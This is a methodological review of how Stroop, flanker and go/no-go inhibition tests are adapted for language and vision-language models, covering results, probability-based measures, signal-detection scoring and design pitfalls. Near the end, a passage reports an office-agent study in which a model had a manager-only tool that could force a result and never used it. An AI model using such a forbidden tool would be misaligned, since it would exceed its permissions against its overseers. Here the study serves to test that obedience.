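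A later, enlarged version of the study found much less interference from single words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on 4,410 items, with 15 colors and varied fonts and backgrounds. Average accuracy in naming the ink was 96.8 percent on congruent trials and 93.1 percent on incongruent ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the squared Stroop task, the averages were 59.1 and 36.6 percent. Both the models and the images had changed since the earlier version, so the reason for the weaker effect on single words is unclear. The paper's text lists flanker tasks among those with drops of 43 to 45 percentage points, but its table gives flanker drops of 1.3 and 3.5 points. The Stroop averages deserve some caution because they come from the same table.

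These results are easier to reconcile with those of Patel and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions suggest. GPT-4o did well with single words in Luo and colleagues' study and named 91 percent of the colors in Patel and colleagues' five-word lists. Its accuracy fell steeply with longer lists, which Luo and colleagues did not use. The answer format also matters, since a model that guesses between two options scores 50 percent, while one that guesses without being given options will usually score much less.

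The studies also compare models with people in different ways. Luo and colleagues look for a similar pattern of errors, and in a short conference version they describe the humanlike control they infer as limited. Patel and colleagues look at how well accuracy holds up, and TechRadar reports human accuracy of about 95 percent in tests lasting up to an hour. A model can show a familiar Stroop effect on one word and still fail on a list that a person would finish with few mistakes.

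### Losing the place in a list

A person naming the colors of 40 printed words can look at each word in turn or follow the list with a finger. A model has to work out which word comes next from the image and the answers it has written so far. If it skips a word, every later answer may be matched to the wrong word, and its accuracy will drop even if it never reads a word instead of naming its color.

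The X strings are the best evidence that difficulty counting through a long list or seeing its colors does not fully explain the collapse. A list of 40 X strings requires the same number of answers in the same order as a list of 40 color words, so models with either problem would have failed here too. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, each string had as many letters as a color word, and this was the only condition in which the models were completely correct.

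Errors on congruent lists can't come from conflict between reading and color naming, because both give the same answer. heise mentions a drop in congruent accuracy at 40 words, which suggests that some of the loss in accuracy has another cause. The abstract calls congruent accuracy excellent, so the loss from other causes is probably small.

Scores on the neutral words would show how much of the remaining loss comes from conflict between color names. heise's account implies that accuracy on these words was below 100 percent, and TechRadar quotes the study as reporting lower accuracy on incongruent words than on neutral ones. Neither gives the neutral score. Suppose a model scores 100 percent on long lists of X strings and 15 percent on incongruent words. If it scores 90 percent on neutral words, 75 of the 85 points it lost are specific to conflicting color words. If it scores 30 percent,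 only 15 are, and the main problem is naming the color of any readable word. The second result would still show a failure of selective attention, but it would be weak evidence that the model could not hold back a competing color name.

Color words could also make a model lose its place in the list. After writing "blue" for the word RED printed in blue, the model might match its answer to the word BLUE elsewhere in the image and continue from there. Because only color words would cause this list-tracking error, excellent scores on X strings and neutral words would not rule it out.

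The scores hint at what the models were doing. A model that read every word on an incongruent list would score zero, while one that named the ink of some other word at random would score about 17 percent if the list used six equally common colors. With 40 words, GPT-4o's 15 percent and Claude's 24 percent are closer to the score for random naming, and Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Supplementary Materials*, described the decline as heading "toward chance levels". The near-zero scores on mixed lists look more like reading, and Dolan reports that the failing models went back to reading the words. But a model that read most words and named the ink of the rest could also score 15 percent, so accuracy alone can't show what the models were doing.

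Wrong answers can show whether the model lost its place in the list or read the word instead of naming its ink. A tester should check whether each wrong answer matches the word printed at that position, which makes it an intrusion error, or the ink of a neighboring word. If many answers match the ink one position earlier or later, the model has lost its place. Printing a number beside each word and asking for numbered answers would make such slips easier to detect and probably rarer. A tester could also present the same 40 words in 40 separate images within one conversation. If accuracy recovers, the problem was handling a crowded image, not following the instruction for a long time.

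### Weak color vision

Perfect scores on X strings show that a model can identify the colors, but the same model may still fail to identify the color of a readable word. Teker and colleagues found this failure in CLIP, a model that scores how well captions fit an image rather than writing text. On incongruent images, CLIP scored the correct caption highest 97.8 percent of the time when the captions named the word, but only about 20 percent of the time when they named the ink color. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters so that they no longer formed a color word, CLIP's choice matched the ink about 78 percent of the time. Changing the font's size or weight made little difference as long as the word stayed legible.

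They then compared the numbers that CLIP computes for different images. Adding a word to a color changed these numbers more than adding a color to a word, so the word was the more prominent feature of the image. Many vision-language models contain such an encoder, which processes the image without receiving the instruction. If the encoder passes on a strong signal for the word and a weak one for the color, the language part may make an intrusion error mainly because of poor input, even though it applies the instruction correctly to what it receives.

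Six small models that write answers also tended to give the printed word in the same study. The main prompt, "What color is the word in this image?", was deliberately ambiguous, so some of these answers may reflect a reasonable reading of the question. All the models were several years old or nearly so. The CLIP results are therefore better evidence of how a word can override a color than of how often current models make this mistake.

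Luo and colleagues used 238 control trials to try to rule out perceptual problems, testing abilities such as recognizing a colored square or reading a single word. The models averaged 85.33 percent, which they call at or near the maximum, but this is still about one error in seven on trials without conflict. Some of the 108 models may also have scored far below the average. It would be safer to score interference only for models that pass the controls and to report the excluded ones separately.

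Congruent trials can't replace such controls. Wang and colleagues also placed labels on photographs and asked about properties such as a person's emotion or the style of a cake. Accuracy was 97.1 percent when the label agreed with the picture and 56.2 percent when it conflicted, a far larger drop than for ink colors. A model that can't recognize emotions can still get the congruent trials right by reading the label, so part of the drop may come from poor recognition. Testing the same photographs without labels would show whether it does.

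Evidence about newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which was not designed to measure inhibition. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Across all models, 73 percent of the wrong answers were on visual perception questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order. Like a Stroop list, it requires the model to match colors to positions in written text, and models from several companies got it wrong.

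Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so the 73 percent figure shows only where failures remain among those questions. It does not mean that vision causes most Stroop errors, but it does make poor vision a plausible explanation for occasional errors in current models. Good scores on standard images may mislead, since *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) argues that models which seem to have overcome the Stroop effect show it again when the question is part of the image. Writing the question into the image also gives the encoder more to read, so a control for that format would use the same layout and question but replace the color word with Xs.

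## Stroop and flanker tests in plain text

Writing the ink color as a word removes the problem of weak color vision and lets language models that accept no images take the test. But it also changes the task, because the word and the ink color now both reach the model as text.

### Turning colors and arrows into words

A text version of a Stroop trial could look like this:

> You will see a word and the color of its ink. Name the ink color and ignore the word. Answer with one color.
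>
> Word: RED
>
> Ink: blue

The correct answer is "blue". Changing one of the two entries turns this incongruent trial into a congruent or neutral one.

In the flanker task, the objects become a string of characters. Hou and colleagues used arrows, so the answer to "> > < > >" is LEFT. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, used letters, as the original flanker experiment did in 1974. A prompt with their rule could read:

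> Find the letter in the middle of the string. For X or C, answer A. For B or V, answer L. Write only that one letter.
>
> B B C B B

The correct answer is A, but the surrounding letters call for L. The string "X X C X X" is congruent even though its letters differ, because X and C require the same answer.

For a fluent reader, reading the word RED is easier than naming the blue ink it is printed in, because naming a color means finding a word for something seen. In the typed trial, both answers are already words in the prompt, and the model only has to choose which one to copy. This removes reading's usual advantage, so it isn't obvious why the entry after "Word:" should be harder to hold back than the entry after "Ink:".

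Stroop found that conflicting words greatly slowed color naming, but conflicting ink hardly slowed reading. A tester can check for a similar asymmetry in a model by reversing the typed instruction to ask for the word instead of the ink. If the model wrongly answers "blue" about as often as it wrongly answered "red" before, it is mixing up the two entries, and neither answer is prepotent. The tester should also swap the order of the entries and which one is in capital letters, since either could favor one answer.

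A tester could restore some of the lost asymmetry by giving the ink color indirectly, for example as the code #0000FF. The model then has to work out "blue" but can still copy "red" from the prompt. Neutral trials with the same codes would show whether the model knows them.

The flanker task loses its spatial layout in plain text. People see the neighboring arrows without trying to, whereas a model receives a sequence of tokens and has to work out which one is in the middle. If tokenization merges two arrows into one token, the middle arrow may not reach the model as a separate unit. De Langis and colleagues checked that no two letters in their strings shared a token. Putting spaces between the characters makes merging less likely.

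Typed flanker strings also allow a shortcut. In "B B C B B", the target is the only letter that differs from the rest, so a model can find it without locating the middle. Adding strings such as "B C B B B" prevents this, because the odd letter is off-center and choosing it gives the wrong answer.

### Stroop results from 54 models

CogBattery, Hou and colleagues' set of 13 tasks, is the broadest test of this kind so far. They ran it on 54 open-weight models from 23 families, such as Llama and Qwen, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the leading commercial models. All but three of the models answered without reasoning first. Nearly all the replies had a usable format, so formatting mistakes can't explain low scores.

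For each task, Hou and colleagues compared the models with human data from the study that supplied the task. The Stroop and flanker data come from a public dataset on self-regulation, which includes 521 people for Stroop and 519 for flanker. The models worked through the same trial sequences as three of the dataset's participants.

On the Stroop task, the models averaged 92.6 percent correct on congruent trials and 55.5 percent on incongruent ones, while people averaged 97.6 and 92.5 percent. Interference, the drop in accuracy from congruent to incongruent trials, was therefore 37.1 percentage points in models and 5.1 in people.

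On incongruent trials, models were wrong 44.5 percent of the time and people 7.5 percent. Models gave the printed word on 37.6 percent of these trials and people on 4.2 percent, so these intrusion errors made up about 85 percent of the models' errors and 56 percent of the human ones.

These shares depend on how many colors the task uses. With three possible answers, half of random errors would match the word, and with four, a third would. Comparing the errors with those on congruent trials avoids this problem. The models gave a wrong answer other than the word on 6.9 percent of incongruent trials, and were wrong on 7.4 percent of congruent trials, where the word is the correct answer. So the conflict added almost no errors other than intrusions.

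This strongly suggests that the models were answering with the word, but not that they were failing to suppress a habit. A model that misunderstood the instruction and reported the word every time would also make only intrusion errors. The averages can't show whether most models made this error on some trials or some models made it on nearly all of them. Scores for each model would help, as would a condition with the reversed instruction. Hou and colleagues don't describe one.

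The gap between models and people was much smaller among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. These models averaged about 9 points of interference, 4.3 more than the human figure of 5.1, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from -3.1 to 14.2 points. Only three of the nine had more interference than people, so a few models account for the positive average difference. The other 45 models must have averaged about 43 points of interference to produce the overall figure.

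Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend between interference and model size across all the models, and nine models from six families are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training. The results therefore don't show that larger models inhibit better. It is safer to conclude that the 37-point average is a poor guide to any model with 27 billion parameters or more.

### Flanker results with and without reasoning

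On the arrow version of the flanker task, conflict lowered the accuracy of the models Hou and colleagues tested by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 5.9 in people. The 6.5-point difference was not statistically significant (95 percent interval −0.6 to 13.7).

This modest average combines two very different groups. Only 18 of the 54 models scored reliably above chance on congruent strings, where all the arrows point the same way. Their interference was about 38 points, 31.9 more than the human figure. The average interference of the other 36 must then have been close to zero. This does not mean they resisted the neighboring arrows better, because a model that guesses on every string is equally inaccurate with and without conflict and so shows no interference.

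Oddly, many models failed on strings such as "> > > > >". They may have had trouble turning typed arrows into LEFT and RIGHT. The cues shown before the arrows in the human task may also have confused some models, since Hou and colleagues typed them into the prompt.

de Langis and colleagues had fewer failures of this kind with letters. They tested six instruction-trained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 series, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used 30 versions of the prompt, which they made by rewording the instructions and changing the layout. The models were nearly perfect on congruent strings but only 40 to 60 percent correct on incongruent ones. People score about 93 to 96 percent on incongruent trials, according to the older experiments that de Langis and colleagues used for comparison.

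Since the task has two answers, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that always followed the neighbors would score zero on incongruent strings, so these models did not always follow them. They may have followed the neighbors on some strings and the middle letter on others, or they may have guessed whenever the letters disagreed. The type of error doesn't show which, because with only two answers every error on an incongruent string matches the neighbors.

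High accuracy on congruent strings does not show that a model can find the middle letter, because any letter in the string leads to the right answer. Strings with neutral neighbors don't test this either. In "H H C H H", only C has an assigned answer, so the model can answer correctly without using position. A better control is to ask for the middle letter of a string such as "K R C T M", where all the letters differ.

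The prompt may have added some errors. Accuracy varied considerably across the 30 versions, and in the sample prompt that de Langis and colleagues print, both worked examples have the answer A. That could bias a model toward A when no answer is clearly more probable, as a run of A answers did in the test by Han and colleagues. A constant bias toward A can't explain the gap between conditions, though, because it would also lower accuracy on congruent strings.

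Reasoning nearly closed the gap:

| Model | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Interference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 47.1% | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 91.0% | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 91.7% | 63.8% | 27.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning on | 99.4% | 98.5% | 0.9 |

The Qwen comparison is cleaner than the Llama one because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off. The reasoning version of Llama had extra training on DeepSeek-R1's output, which could have changed more than its use of reasoning. The paper calls the Qwen model Qwen3-32B in the text but Qwen2-32B in the table.

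The models wrote at least several hundred tokens of reasoning per string, for a task that people finish in under half a second. One reasoning text discussed whether "middle" might mean the third letter rather than the exact center. With that much text, a model can list the letters, count them and look up the rule, so near-perfect accuracy no longer shows that it can hold back a quick answer. The accuracy does show that the direct-answer models' errors are avoidable. It also shows that a flanker score for a model with an optional reasoning mode is hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether reasoning was on.

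### Reaction times that a model writes itself

Stroop and flanker conflict mainly slows people's responses, so researchers have looked for an equivalent in models. In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, Zhang, Qiu and Zhao report that GPT-4o averaged 89 milliseconds of reaction-time interference on a typed Stroop task, compared with 52 milliseconds in people.

However, GPT-4o made these times up. Zhang and colleagues asked it to give a "calculation time" in milliseconds with each answer and to simulate realistic human responses, including hesitation and errors. Their prompt named the Stroop interference task and listed its congruent, incongruent and neutral conditions. Books and articles often describe the Stroop effect, so GPT-4o could have written longer times for incongruent trials because its training text said people are slower on them. The 89 milliseconds measure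 how well the model imitates a participant and can't show how hard the trials were for it.

The study covered more than inhibition. It compared GPT-4o with 1,970 Mandarin-speaking adults on five tasks and with another 39 adults on three more. The model reproduced three familiar human patterns:

- longer times on incongruent Stroop trials
- shorter digit spans when repeating the digits backward
- lower accuracy when comparing each digit with one further back in a sequence

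GPT-4o made no errors in the go/no-go task, so it did not reproduce the human difficulty with withholding a response. People remembered fewer digits when the digits appeared for 750 milliseconds instead of 1,750, but GPT-4o showed no such difference, which is unsurprising because the durations were only words in its prompt. When the task switched between two rules, the extra time GPT-4o wrote down was much smaller than the human delay.

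The results don't strongly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Stroop and go/no-go probably rely on different computations. The model replicated one pattern and not the other, but the Stroop pattern comes from response times it invented and the go/no-go pattern from choices it actually made, so the discrepancy could reflect the measures and not the underlying abilities. The 120 simulated participants were also repeated runs of GPT-4o, so their agreement shows that this model is consistent but is little evidence about language models in general.

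### Probability as a substitute for time

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the tokens it wrote. Unlike the invented times, these come from the model's own computation, and they can show how strongly another answer competed. The time a standard language model takes to write a one-word answer is a poor measure of conflict, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the choice is easy or hard.

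A common measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability:

surprisal = −log P(correct answer)

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) explains that researchers often assume higher surprisal corresponds to longer human response times. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.999 on a congruent trial and 0.9 on an incongruent one. At temperature zero, it would answer correctly both times, but the surprisal of "blue" would rise from 0.001 to 0.105 nats.

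de Langis and colleagues found such a drop on the flanker task. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the correct answer a lower probability on incongruent strings. Psychologists also usually analyze reaction times on correct trials only. But these models got about half the incongruent strings wrong, and the strings they got right were probably the easier ones, so the measured drop may understate the conflict.

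Surprisal can also rise for reasons unrelated to conflict. In the example above, the remaining 0.1 of probability might belong to "red", or to "The" as the start of "The ink is blue." The log-probability margin between "blue" and "red" distinguishes these cases. It is 2.2 nats if "red" has the full 0.1 and 6.8 nats if "red" has only 0.001, although surprisal is the same in both cases.

On a congruent trial, the correct answer and the word are the same, so this margin doesn't exist. The tester can instead measure interference against a neutral trial, as the difference in the margin between "blue" and "red" for SHIP in blue and RED in blue. Wang made a similar comparison with redefined words. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* scored its image version by the log-probability of the correct color word, which works in every condition but doesn't show which competing word gained probability.

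Zhang and colleagues used measures that cover the whole reply. One was perplexity, which for a reply of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(t_i))

where p(t_i) is the probability of the i-th token. A value of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. Perplexity was higher on incongruent Stroop trials than on congruent or neutral ones, and it correlated with the times that GPT-4o wrote (r = 0.31).

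This average can hide a close choice between keys. If the chosen key in a 20-token reply has a probability of one half and every other token has a probability of one, perplexity is only about 1.04. The reply also contains the invented time, whose digits may well be less predictable than the key. Higher perplexity on incongruent trials could therefore reflect GPT-4o's uncertainty about the time. Recording only the key's probability, in a reply without a time, would remove this ambiguity.

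Perplexity was also higher on no-go than on go trials, even though GPT-4o made no errors. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of inhibitory conflict inside the model. But the two kinds of trial required different replies, "I choose to press the J key" and "I choose not to press any key", so perplexity may have differed because one sentence is less predictable than the other.

Even a well-chosen probability measure can't be converted directly into a reaction time. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* notes that different models give very different surprisal values and that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better. Researchers therefore have to test whether surprisal tracks response time for each task. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) adds that a correlation with human effort doesn't identify the process that causes the effort. In a Stroop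 test, the probabilities can show that the word reduced the model's preference for the correct color, but not that the model suppressed anything or how many milliseconds the effect corresponds to.

For reasoning models, the number of tokens written before the answer is another candidate. The evidence is mixed:

- *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares token counts with human response times for questions about the best explanation of a situation. The two were correlated even after adjusting for the length of the question, which by itself strongly predicted human times.
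- *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research in which reasoning models wrote more when material ran against common associations, a situation closer to the Stroop task.
- *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token counts and human times on 50 items with invented words, although one model, o4-mini, did show a positive relationship.

On the flanker task, de Langis and colleagues found that reasoning was equally long for congruent and incongruent strings. This is the one task here that psychologists use to measure interference, and token counts showed none. A model may spend most of its tokens on every trial restating the rule and checking its work, so any extra effort from conflict could be too small to notice. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) likewise calls token count a coarse measure of how much computation a model does. Token counts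 are easy to record, but a tester should not treat equal lengths as evidence that there was no conflict.

### Choices for the designer

The purpose of the test determines how closely it should follow the human task. Reusing human trial sequences, as Hou and colleagues did, makes it easier to compare error patterns with existing data. Giving the typed trials to a new group of people would make the comparison fairer, but would require recruiting them. To test whether a model can override a strong habit, redefined words or altered proverbs are a better choice than color labels, because pretraining clearly favors one answer and the tester can measure by how much.

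With only two possible answers, scoring is simple and the classic flanker rule fits, but every error looks like an intrusion. A Stroop test can easily use four or more colors, which helps a tester distinguish reading the word from guessing. For a flanker test, a tester could assign a different answer to each of four letters and check whether errors match the neighboring letters' answer more often than the unused answers.

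Letters seem a safer choice than arrows for smaller models, given how many failed on congruent arrows, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so a short pilot with both formats is worthwhile. Arrows have the advantage of familiar directions, whereas a letter rule also tests whether the model can recall which letter goes with which answer. In either format, varying the string length prevents a model from succeeding by always choosing the third character, but it makes the middle harder to find.

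Congruent trials are the usual baseline in human studies, so using them keeps the results comparable. Neutral trials are better for measuring how much conflict impairs performance, because on congruent trials the irrelevant word or neighbors can help the model reach the right answer. Including both is easy in a text test and shows how much of the difference between congruent and incongruent trials comes from this help and how much from conflict.

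Direct answers are best for detecting interference because their probabilities still reflect the competition between the two responses. Reasoning mode is better for predicting how a model will behave in a product that uses reasoning. A tester who can run only one setting should choose the one that matches the claim being tested. Measuring how much reasoning helps requires running the same model in both settings.

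A single prompt is enough for a demonstration, but ranking models requires several wordings of the prompt. If the budget is fixed, cutting repetitions is probably wiser than cutting wordings, since a model at temperature zero usually gives the same answer to a repeated prompt.

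## Go/no-go tests: withholding an answer

In a go/no-go task, a person withholds a response by doing nothing. But a chat model must produce at least the token that ends its turn, so a tester has to decide what counts as a withheld response.

### Three ways to define withholding

The model can print a word that stands for not responding, return an empty reply, or leave an available tool unused. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or payment system, that the model uses by writing a request in a set format.

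| Definition | Go trial | No-go trial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed word | Write PRESS | Write WITHHOLD | Both are replies, so there may be nothing to hold back |
| Empty reply | Write an answer | End the turn at once | The model may never have learned to do this |
| Unused tool | Call the tool | Don't call it | The model may have had no tendency to call it |

The printed word is the easiest to run and score. Hou and colleagues used it with color words as the signals. *Centaur* (2024) uses a similar convention for human data, turning the go/no-go records of 463 people into text and writing each withheld response as "press nothing".

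However, PRESS and WITHHOLD are both replies, so the task may only test whether a model can sort stimuli into two categories. It would be the same task with any other pair of labels, such as CAT and DOG.

The symbol a model outputs for silence can even become its habitual response. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when an assistant should speak in a group conversation. Because a model must output something at every turn, they used a single symbol for silence. According to *Why2Speak* (2026), only about 13 percent of the decision points in the *When2Speak* data call for speech, which is roughly the reverse of a go/no-go task. After training on these examples, models missed about half of the occasions when they should have spoken. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good decisions reduced this to around 20 percent.

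The printed-word version can still test inhibition, but only if the tester first makes PRESS the stronger response.

### Building the habit of responding

Three quarters of the trials in Hedge and colleagues' task were go trials, and a tester who wants a stronger habit can use 90 percent. Hou and colleagues kept earlier trials in the model's input by leaving recent ones visible, and Zhang and colleagues did so by running each participant simulated by GPT-4o in one continuous conversation.

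A visible history affects some models more than others. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had models choose repeatedly between actions that brought different rewards. Gemma 2 2B became more certain of the most frequent action as it was repeated in the input, even when that action brought little reward. The 27-billion-parameter version largely lacked this bias and became less certain with more repetitions. Han and colleagues likewise found that a run of A answers had less effect on larger models. A test with 90 percent go trials may therefore create a strong habit in one model and none in another.

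A tester can check whether the habit has formed by varying the share of go trials, for example 50, 75 and 90 percent. If it has, false alarms should become more common as the share rises, and also when a no-go trial follows a long run of go trials. For models that make no errors, the tester can measure the log-probability margin between WITHHOLD and PRESS on no-go trials, which should shrink in the same conditions.

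Random sequences are inefficient for studying runs of go trials, because long runs are rare and can't occur near the start, when the conversation is still short. It is better to write the histories by hand. Each could contain 15 go and 5 no-go trials with correct answers, ending in a run of one, three or nine go trials. The model then receives a no-go trial, with a separate conversation for each history. This keeps input length and the share of go trials constant, and it prevents the model from treating an early mistake as an example for later answers.

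The tester should swap the go and no-go colors in half of the histories, in case the model associates one of them with pressing. If false alarms and margins stay the same regardless of the share of go trials or the length of a run of them, there is no sign that the trials created a habit, so a low false-alarm rate is poor evidence of restraint.

### Hits, false alarms and response bias

Signal detection theory combines the false-alarm rate with the hit rate, which is the share of go trials on which the model presses. It assumes that each trial gives the responder some amount of evidence for pressing, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. The curve for go trials lies higher than the one for no-go trials, and the responder presses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers describe this picture:

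d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the responder tells go trials from no-go trials. The number c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative c means a bias toward pressing.

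Suppose a model has a hit rate of .95 and a false-alarm rate of .20. Then z(.95) is 1.645 and z(.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 2.49 and c is −0.40. A second model with a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .05 has the same d′, but its c is +0.40. The second model makes a quarter as many false alarms because it responds less often on both kinds of trial, not because it distinguishes them better. An instruction such as "when in doubt, withhold" could turn the first pattern into the second.

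A prepotent response is itself a bias toward responding, so a stronger habit could appear mainly as a more negative c rather than a lower d′. A tester should report both measures, along with the raw hit and false-alarm rates, and compare them between the conditions with few and many go trials.

Perfect scores don't give a finite d′, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Hou and colleagues use a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of presses and 1 to the number of trials, separately for go and no-go trials. With this correction, a model that makes no errors in 450 go trials and 50 no-go trials has a hit rate of 450.5/451, or .9989, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/51, or .0098. Its d′ is then 5.39 and its c is −0.36.

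The c value suggests a bias toward pressing in a model that never pressed wrongly. It arises only because the test has more go trials than no-go trials, so the correction changes the false-alarm rate more. The d′ value also depends on the size of the test:

| Go trials | No-go trials | Errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 0 | 3.68 | −0.46 |
| 450 | 50 | 0 | 5.39 | −0.36 |
| 250 | 250 | 0 | 5.76 | 0.00 |
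| 450 | 50 | 1 false alarm | 4.95 | −0.58 |

A model that makes one false alarm in the longer test thus gets a higher d′ than a model with a perfect score in the shortest one. Hou and colleagues also limit the corrected rates to between .001 and .999, which caps d′ at 6.18 for any number of trials. Values of d′ near these limits are comparable only between models tested on the same numbers of trials. For a model with a perfect score, the false alarm count and an upper limit on the true rate are clearer than d′. Zero false alarms in 50 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

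### Results with PRESS and WITHHOLD

In CogBattery, the 54 models pressed on .254 of no-go trials on average, compared with .214 for the 521 people in the human dataset. The difference of .040 was not reliable (95 percent interval −.065 to .191).

As in the flanker task, the average combines very different models. In 45 of the 54, hits were reliably more common than false alarms. These 45 had an average false-alarm rate of about .165, slightly below the human figure, which implies that the other nine pressed on about 70 percent of no-go trials. The responses of those nine hardly depended on the color. They may have misunderstood the rule or favored the word PRESS, so their false alarms are weak evidence of failed restraint.

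The nine largest models, with 27 billion parameters or more, made no false alarms, and they did this without writing out any reasoning first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people were about 11 percentage points less accurate on no-go trials than on go trials. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed GPT-4o's perfect score little, which makes it less likely that the model considered a wrong answer nearly as probable as the right one.

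Such a ceiling shows that a model can apply the rule to a visible color word, but not that it held back a press. Without time pressure or a hand that is ready to move, the remaining source of difficulty is the run of earlier go trials. The results with Gemma 2 suggest that this run may have little effect on a large model. The test also can't rank the models that reach the ceiling.

### Making the task harder without changing it

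Colors that are hard to tell apart would produce more errors, but these could be recognition errors. A list of 30 no-go colors would mostly test whether the model can keep track of the list. To keep measuring inhibition, the tester should strengthen the go response and leave the rule simple.

The tester can first try more go trials and longer runs. If the model still makes no errors, the tester can replace PRESS with a response that the model already tends to give. For example, the instruction might be to answer each question in one word, but to write WITHHOLD if the question ends with a star. For "What is the capital of France? *", the competing response is "Paris", which almost any chat model would give without the rule. This habit comes from training rather than from earlier trials, and the tester can measure its strength by removing the rule from the prompt.

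Researchers can also swap the rule halfway through, so that the no-go color is one the model has already pressed for. However, an error could then mean that the model lost track of which rule applies. A comparison block can introduce the second rule with two new colors, which requires the same updating but involves no old habit.

In each case, if the hit rate and accuracy on no-go trials both fall, the task has probably become harder in general. The stronger response is a more likely cause if false alarms increase while the hit rate stays high.

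### Models told to say nothing

An empty reply seems closer to human withholding than the word WITHHOLD. *The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post, describes an experiment with two of Google's small Gemma models. The 60 prompts included 20 ordinary questions, 20 requests for silence such as "Say nothing", and 20 borderline cases. For about nine in ten prompts, the probability that the model would end its turn immediately was practically zero. The best of several specially written prompts was "Your output must be empty and contain no characters whatsoever". It raised that probability to 3.34 percent in Gemma 2, but the model still began its reply with a line break.

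The author then trained the smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, on nine examples that paired a request for silence with an empty reply. Afterwards, the model gave an empty reply to 38 of the 60 prompts, including all 20 requests for silence, and still answered all 20 ordinary questions. Nine examples are unlikely to have created a general ability to suppress habits. More plausibly, the model had lacked a link between the request and an empty reply. In the blog post, the author attributes this to the model's earlier training data containing no empty replies, but doesn't check the data.

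Larger models may not have this difficulty. *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting*, a self-published preprint, reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly returned empty output when prompts told them to embody concepts of nothingness. They did so for more concepts when the prompt explicitly allowed silence. Embodying a concept is a different task from obeying a rule not to reply, so this result shows at most that these models can produce an empty reply.

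Models can also return empty replies for reasons unrelated to restraint. A reasoning model may use up its token limit before it starts the visible answer. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, recorded an empty final reply from Claude Fable 5 in 162 of 2,154 attempts. These replies carried a content-filter flag and typically arrived in 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for the model's other replies. Nobody had asked the model to stay silent, so counting these replies as successful no-go trials would credit it for what a filter did. Testers should therefore record why the output ended for each empty reply. The scoring program should also distinguish an empty reply from one that contains only spaces or line breaks.

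In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested partial silence by asking six models for a final answer with no other text. On questions with open-ended answers, in the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully switched off, strict instructions raised the share of compliant replies from almost none to about 40 percent, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Extra text was less common on yes/no questions, for which the models had less to work out. The loss of accuracy suggests that the extra text was partly useful to the models. Unlike a press on a no-go trial, which has no such use, the extra text therefore reflects both a habit of explaining and a need to write out intermediate steps.

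Real-time assistants offer a more natural form of silence because they receive sound and video continuously and can let time pass without speaking. Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Life*, tested 12 configurations of such models on 400 videos, 110 of which required silence throughout. Reminding the models of their task increased the share of needed interventions they made by up to 17 percentage points, but it also added about 4.6 unwanted responses per minute of expected silence. A shift in c would produce this combination of more hits and more false alarms. However, a tester can't calculate d′ directly because a minute of silence doesn't contain a fixed number of no-go trials. Dividing the recording into equal intervals would create these trials, but the result would depend on the interval length.

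### Models told not to use a tool

A test in which the model must leave a tool unused avoids the problem of the empty reply, since the model can still write text or use other tools. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) comes closest to a no-go trial of this kind. Xu and Wu tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks, each with a queue of items to complete. In one task, the model had to assign accounting codes to five invoices. One invoice had no contract, and under the rules the model had to suspend it. The model also had a tool that would force the code through, but the instructions reserved that tool for a manager.

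The model never used the forbidden tool in 840 runs, with either low or maximum reasoning. Xu and Wu grouped the runs by model version, task version and reasoning level. Within a group, the true rate of forbidden tool use could still be as high as 3.5 percent for one model version and 5.2 percent for the other. In 30 runs, the model learned while the item was still open that using the forbidden tool would count toward its target, and it set the item aside anyway.

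These results show reliable obedience in simple tasks, but the study has no condition without the prohibition. The model may have had little tendency to use the tool, even though the target gave it a reason to. A better no-go test would have the model use the same tool successfully on a long run of items, then present an item on which the rule forbids using it. The tester would also run that item without the rule. A malformed tool request should count as an attempted call, since the model did not withhold it.

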